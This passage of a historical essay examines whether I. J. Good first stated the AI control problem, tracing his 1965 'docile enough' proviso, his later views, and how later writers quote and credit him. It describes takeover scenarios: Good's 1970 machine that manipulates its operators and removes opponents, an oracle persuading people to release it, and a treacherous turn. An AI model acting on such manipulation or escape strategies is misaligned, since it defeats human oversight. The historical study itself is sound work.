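| Does the outcome depend on what people do? | Yes, on the aim they give the machines | Yes, on the purpose they choose and how well they understand the machines |
| Why is control hard? | No explanation | Machines act too fast, and in ways too unforeseen, for people to know when to step in |
| How might people keep control? | Give machines the aim of serving people; lengthen the transition | Make sure of the purpose beforehand; keep understanding in step with performance |

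Good's passage meets the looser standard if extermination by machines counts as losing control of them, which seems fair, but it does not meet the stricter one. He wanted a longer transition so that people could adapt to the new situation, and he says nothing about using the extra time to work out how to manage the machines. He therefore does not present the short transition as a reason why control is hard, though it might be read as one.

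Wiener was ahead of Good in explaining why an obvious precaution might fail. The doubt about him concerns the first question, because he never says that machines will surpass people in general, and his argument about speed applies to machines no cleverer than their owners. It seems too strict to conclude that he described only a wider problem of which the control problem is one case, since he expected the level at which the brain stays ahead to keep rising and thought the danger would grow as it did. But neither Wiener nor Good considers a machine that works out how to stop people from switching it off.

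Good and Wiener differed less in their remedies than in their arguments. Both wanted people to settle a machine's purpose in advance, and both saw some value in not going too fast. Unlike Wiener, Good wrote as if the right aim were easy to state, and the aim he chose is very nearly the directive that the machines in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* carry out with terrible results. Wiener's warning that a machine might be given only a colourful imitation of the intended purpose applies to Good's aim as much as to any other.

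## Good's 1965 sentence and how the credit was given

Good's most famous passage, from his 1965 paper, is about keeping a machine under control. It does not repeat his 1958 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings. The paper grew out of talks to a conference on biocommunications in October 1962 and to a meeting of engineers the following January. Good described the published text as a "slightly amended version" of his April 1963 draft.

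The changes were slight, so the proviso was probably in the 1963 draft. Good may even have said it aloud in 1962, but there is no evidence that he did, so 1965 is the safe date. Even October 1962 is more than two years after Wiener's article in *Science*, so the choice of date doesn't change the order of the candidates.

### From the definition to the proviso

Good argues that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines than they can. The result, he writes, would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He then makes the claim about the last invention, with its proviso.

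"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better one might find each further improvement harder than the last, which would slow progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds a condition Good left out: the rounds of improvement must be fast enough and must not quickly level off. Good's definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but a large team would presumably have built it, and a machine that outdoes each member may not outdo the team. The proviso doesn't depend on the explosion, though, because a machine that far surpassed everyone would be hard to control even if it never improved itself.

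Read literally, the proviso qualifies only the claim about inventions. If the machine is not docile, people will still need to invent something, presumably a way to control it. Good leaves implicit that they might not get the chance to invent it.

Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. He gives little argument for this, beyond saying that the machine would offer the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes him to mean that people would otherwise kill themselves off, which seems right. Good therefore saw danger both in having no such machine and in having one that would not cooperate. He doesn't discuss what to do if people can't both build the machine early and make sure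 beforehand that it will cooperate.

### What the machine would be worth

Good tried to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million (£10<sup>11</sup>) to the world. Good called this sum a "keynes" and suggested that valuing the machine at one "megakeynes", a million keynes or £10<sup>17</sup>, might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the investment would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

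Good added that "the sign is uncertain". This undermines the whole calculation, even if it sounds like a joke, because the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes. He mentions the possibility that the human race will become redundant, then immediately asks whether a machine could feel pain and, assuming that people would still be able to dismantle it, whether they should do so when it becomes obsolete.

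If a good machine is worth one megakeynes, a bad one costs the same amount, and the probability of a good one is *p*, then the expected value is (2*p* − 1) megakeynes, which is zero when *p* is one half and negative below that. Raising *p* by one percentage point is worth £2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or twenty million times what Good thought anyone would pay for the machine. His figures therefore imply that research on control would be worth far more than it cost. But Good never drew this conclusion, so he should not get credit for the argument.

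### Whether the proviso works

The obvious objection is that the proviso is circular. Good's plan is to ask the machine how to control it, but the machine will give a true and complete answer only if it is already docile. People must therefore have some control over the machine before they ask.

Good does not explain how to make a machine docile. He expects people to educate it by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, but only describes this as a way for it to learn language and meaning. Immediately after the proviso, he recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. That machine is clearly not docile, yet Good treats its refusal as an obstacle to progress rather than a warning. He replies that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition.

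Another difficulty is that the proviso covers only the first machine. Good says in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all the rest, on principles he won't try to guess, so instructions for controlling the first may not work on its successors. People could ask each new machine how to control it, but then every one would have to be docile.

The best reply to the charge of circularity relies on the word "enough". Getting honest answers from a machine may be much easier than controlling everything it does. A machine that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm, and people can check its answers, compare them with those of other machines, or ignore them. If so, a modestly docile machine could help us gain much more control. Good suggested something similar for ethics in 1982, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. After 2,500 years, philosophers had not solved the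 problems that a designer of an ethical machine might need to solve, and Good thought one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the solutions.

The reply's weak point is that people can check advice only as far as they understand it, and a machine that wanted to escape control would have most to gain by misleading them on this subject. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that works on the problem, warns that even a machine used only as a question-answering "oracle" could talk people into releasing it. It adds that people would be tempted to release it anyway, because with more access it could achieve more of what they built it for. A record of honest answers would not prove much either, because the machine might still make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In Vinge's example of the imprisoned fast thinker, the prisoner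 also escapes by giving helpful advice.

### Good's later views

Good himself supplied one of the best objections to the proviso five years later. In "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970), he answered people who thought being ready to switch off the power would be enough. In the extract that lukeprog prints, he said the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

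Good's 1970 description states the control problem much better than his 1965 sentence. He identifies an obvious precaution and explains how a clever machine would defeat it, which is what the stricter standard requires. Turing had mentioned the switch without asking whether it would work, and Wiener had worried that people would not know when to use it, but Good described a machine that makes sure nobody can use it. He wrote this ten years after Wiener's article, so it shows only that he gave a new reason why control is hard, not that he was the first to explain why.

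The passage also weakens the proviso, because the machine begins its takeover by giving advice that people accept. Good does not seem to have connected the two. He wanted other people to work on the subject and proposed an association to consider it. He hoped they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

By the end of the century Good was much gloomier. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion. The documentary film-maker James Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that nobody read it out at the ceremony, and that he got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of many years. In the biography, Good recalls his opening sentence about the survival of man, written during the Cold War, and says he now suspects that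 "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought we were lemmings, and that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

In 1965 Good had left the outcome open, subject to a proviso. If Barrat's quotation is accurate, by 1998 he predicted a machine takeover and no longer thought that people could affect the outcome, though his reason was rivalry between countries, not the cleverness of machines. This doesn't show whether he was first to articulate the control problem, but it suggests that the proviso was more than a passing joke to him, since he was still worrying about its subject more than thirty years later.

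### What Good claimed for himself

Good wrote that it was "curious" how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction. He did not say that he was the first to make it.

Good was probably complaining that people neglected the intelligence explosion, and his remark covered the proviso only because it was in the same sentence. He may have been thinking of control, since the remark follows the proviso, but the example he soon gives of someone who had missed the point concerns the explosion. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to construct human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, a machine costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He said Bowden's mistake showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence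 explosion.

Good cites three works for the intelligence explosion, all his own: a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, the 1959 IBM report, and a 1962 essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". He cites nothing for the proviso. His reference list has more than a hundred entries, including two papers by Arthur Samuel on machines that play games, but none by Turing, Wiener or Butler.

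A gap in a reference list is weak evidence, particularly here, because Good had worked beside Turing and talked to Wiener and must have known about both men's interests. He may have thought the proviso too obvious to need a source. The list does show that he regarded the explosion as a subject he had been writing about since 1951, but it gives no sign that he thought of control the same way.

Good even left the proviso about docility out of his own conclusions. He says there that people will more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be the last invention they need to make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

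### Quotations that leave out the proviso

Many later writers have made the same cut. Barrat complained that people who quote the paragraph almost always omit the sentence about survival at the start of the paper and the second half of the sentence about the last invention. MIRI ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", which is surprising in a document largely about the danger of such machines. The quotation site organism.earth does the same in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Neither version marks the omission with an ellipsis, so readers are likely to take Good for a simple enthusiast.

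*Historical Roots (1950–2015)* keeps the proviso but shortens it to "docile enough… to keep under control", and drops the words "to tell us how". The shortened version is almost a tautology, since a machine that is docile enough to control is one that people can control. It omits Good's proposal that the machine should explain how to control it, and his hint that people would not know how to do it themselves. Barrat emphasizes this hint. He takes Good to believe that people will have to learn the method from the machine, which is a natural reading, though Good doesn't say so explicitly.

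Barrat's "almost always" is an exaggeration, because Burden and colleagues, Bostrom and jefftk all include the proviso. But jefftk had only seen the paper cited for this one paragraph, and most of the rest of the paper is about other things, such as how a brain stores and recalls meanings. Good's reputation as a writer on control therefore depends heavily on how much of the paper people quote.

### Who later writers put first

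Most of the credit Good receives is for the intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's in the passage reproduced on Bookmate. Burden and colleagues write that Good first posited the explosion, and say only that his final sentence "hints at the possible risks". History of Information credits him with the concept of the technological singularity, though Barrat notes that Good never used the word "singularity". None of them claims that he was the first to state the control problem.

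John von Neumann is a rival for even this narrower credit. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* puts him before Good, based on a conversation that the mathematician Stan Ulam reported, in which von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. But Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, and turned to Good for the idea of superhuman intelligence.

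Writers tracing the danger, rather than the explosion, usually begin with someone other than Good. The timeline by lukeprog opens with Butler in 1863. *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's classification of large-scale AI risks, also starts with Butler and Čapek, counting Butler's letter as fiction. It then lists Turing, Wiener and finally Good, whom it credits with drawing attention to the "additional threat" that rapid self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. That is a fair description of what he added, although he left readers to connect the explosion to the loss of control.

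Two other accounts give Turing more of the credit. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces artificial superintelligence back "at least" to Good's paper and Turing's 1951 broadcast, but he calls only Turing's remarks a warning. His quotation omits the pigs and rats, which makes Turing sound more worried than he did on the radio. *Superintelligence Strategy* also starts with Turing in 1951, then says that Good "later warned" of an intelligence explosion that would leave humans behind. "Warned" is an odd word, since Good opened his paper by saying that people needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive.

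The plainest claim that Good stated the control problem appears on a much less authoritative website. You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, an undated page that discusses the state of research in 2026, credits him with "naming the control problem in a subordinate clause". It also claims that the clause contains everything researchers now call the alignment problem, including corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. That is more than one short clause can support. Good asked for a docile machine, and corrigibility is a reasonable modern name for part of what he wanted, but he did not explain in 1965 why a machine might lack it.

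The same website, Orange Pill Wiki, has a page titled *Norbert Wiener* that calls his 1960 article the earliest articulation of the alignment problem. Its page on Good treats control and alignment as the same problem, and its page on Wiener includes the difficulty of stopping a machine once it is running. The website therefore credits both men with much the same idea, rather than crediting one with the problem of stopping a machine and the other with the problem of choosing its purpose.
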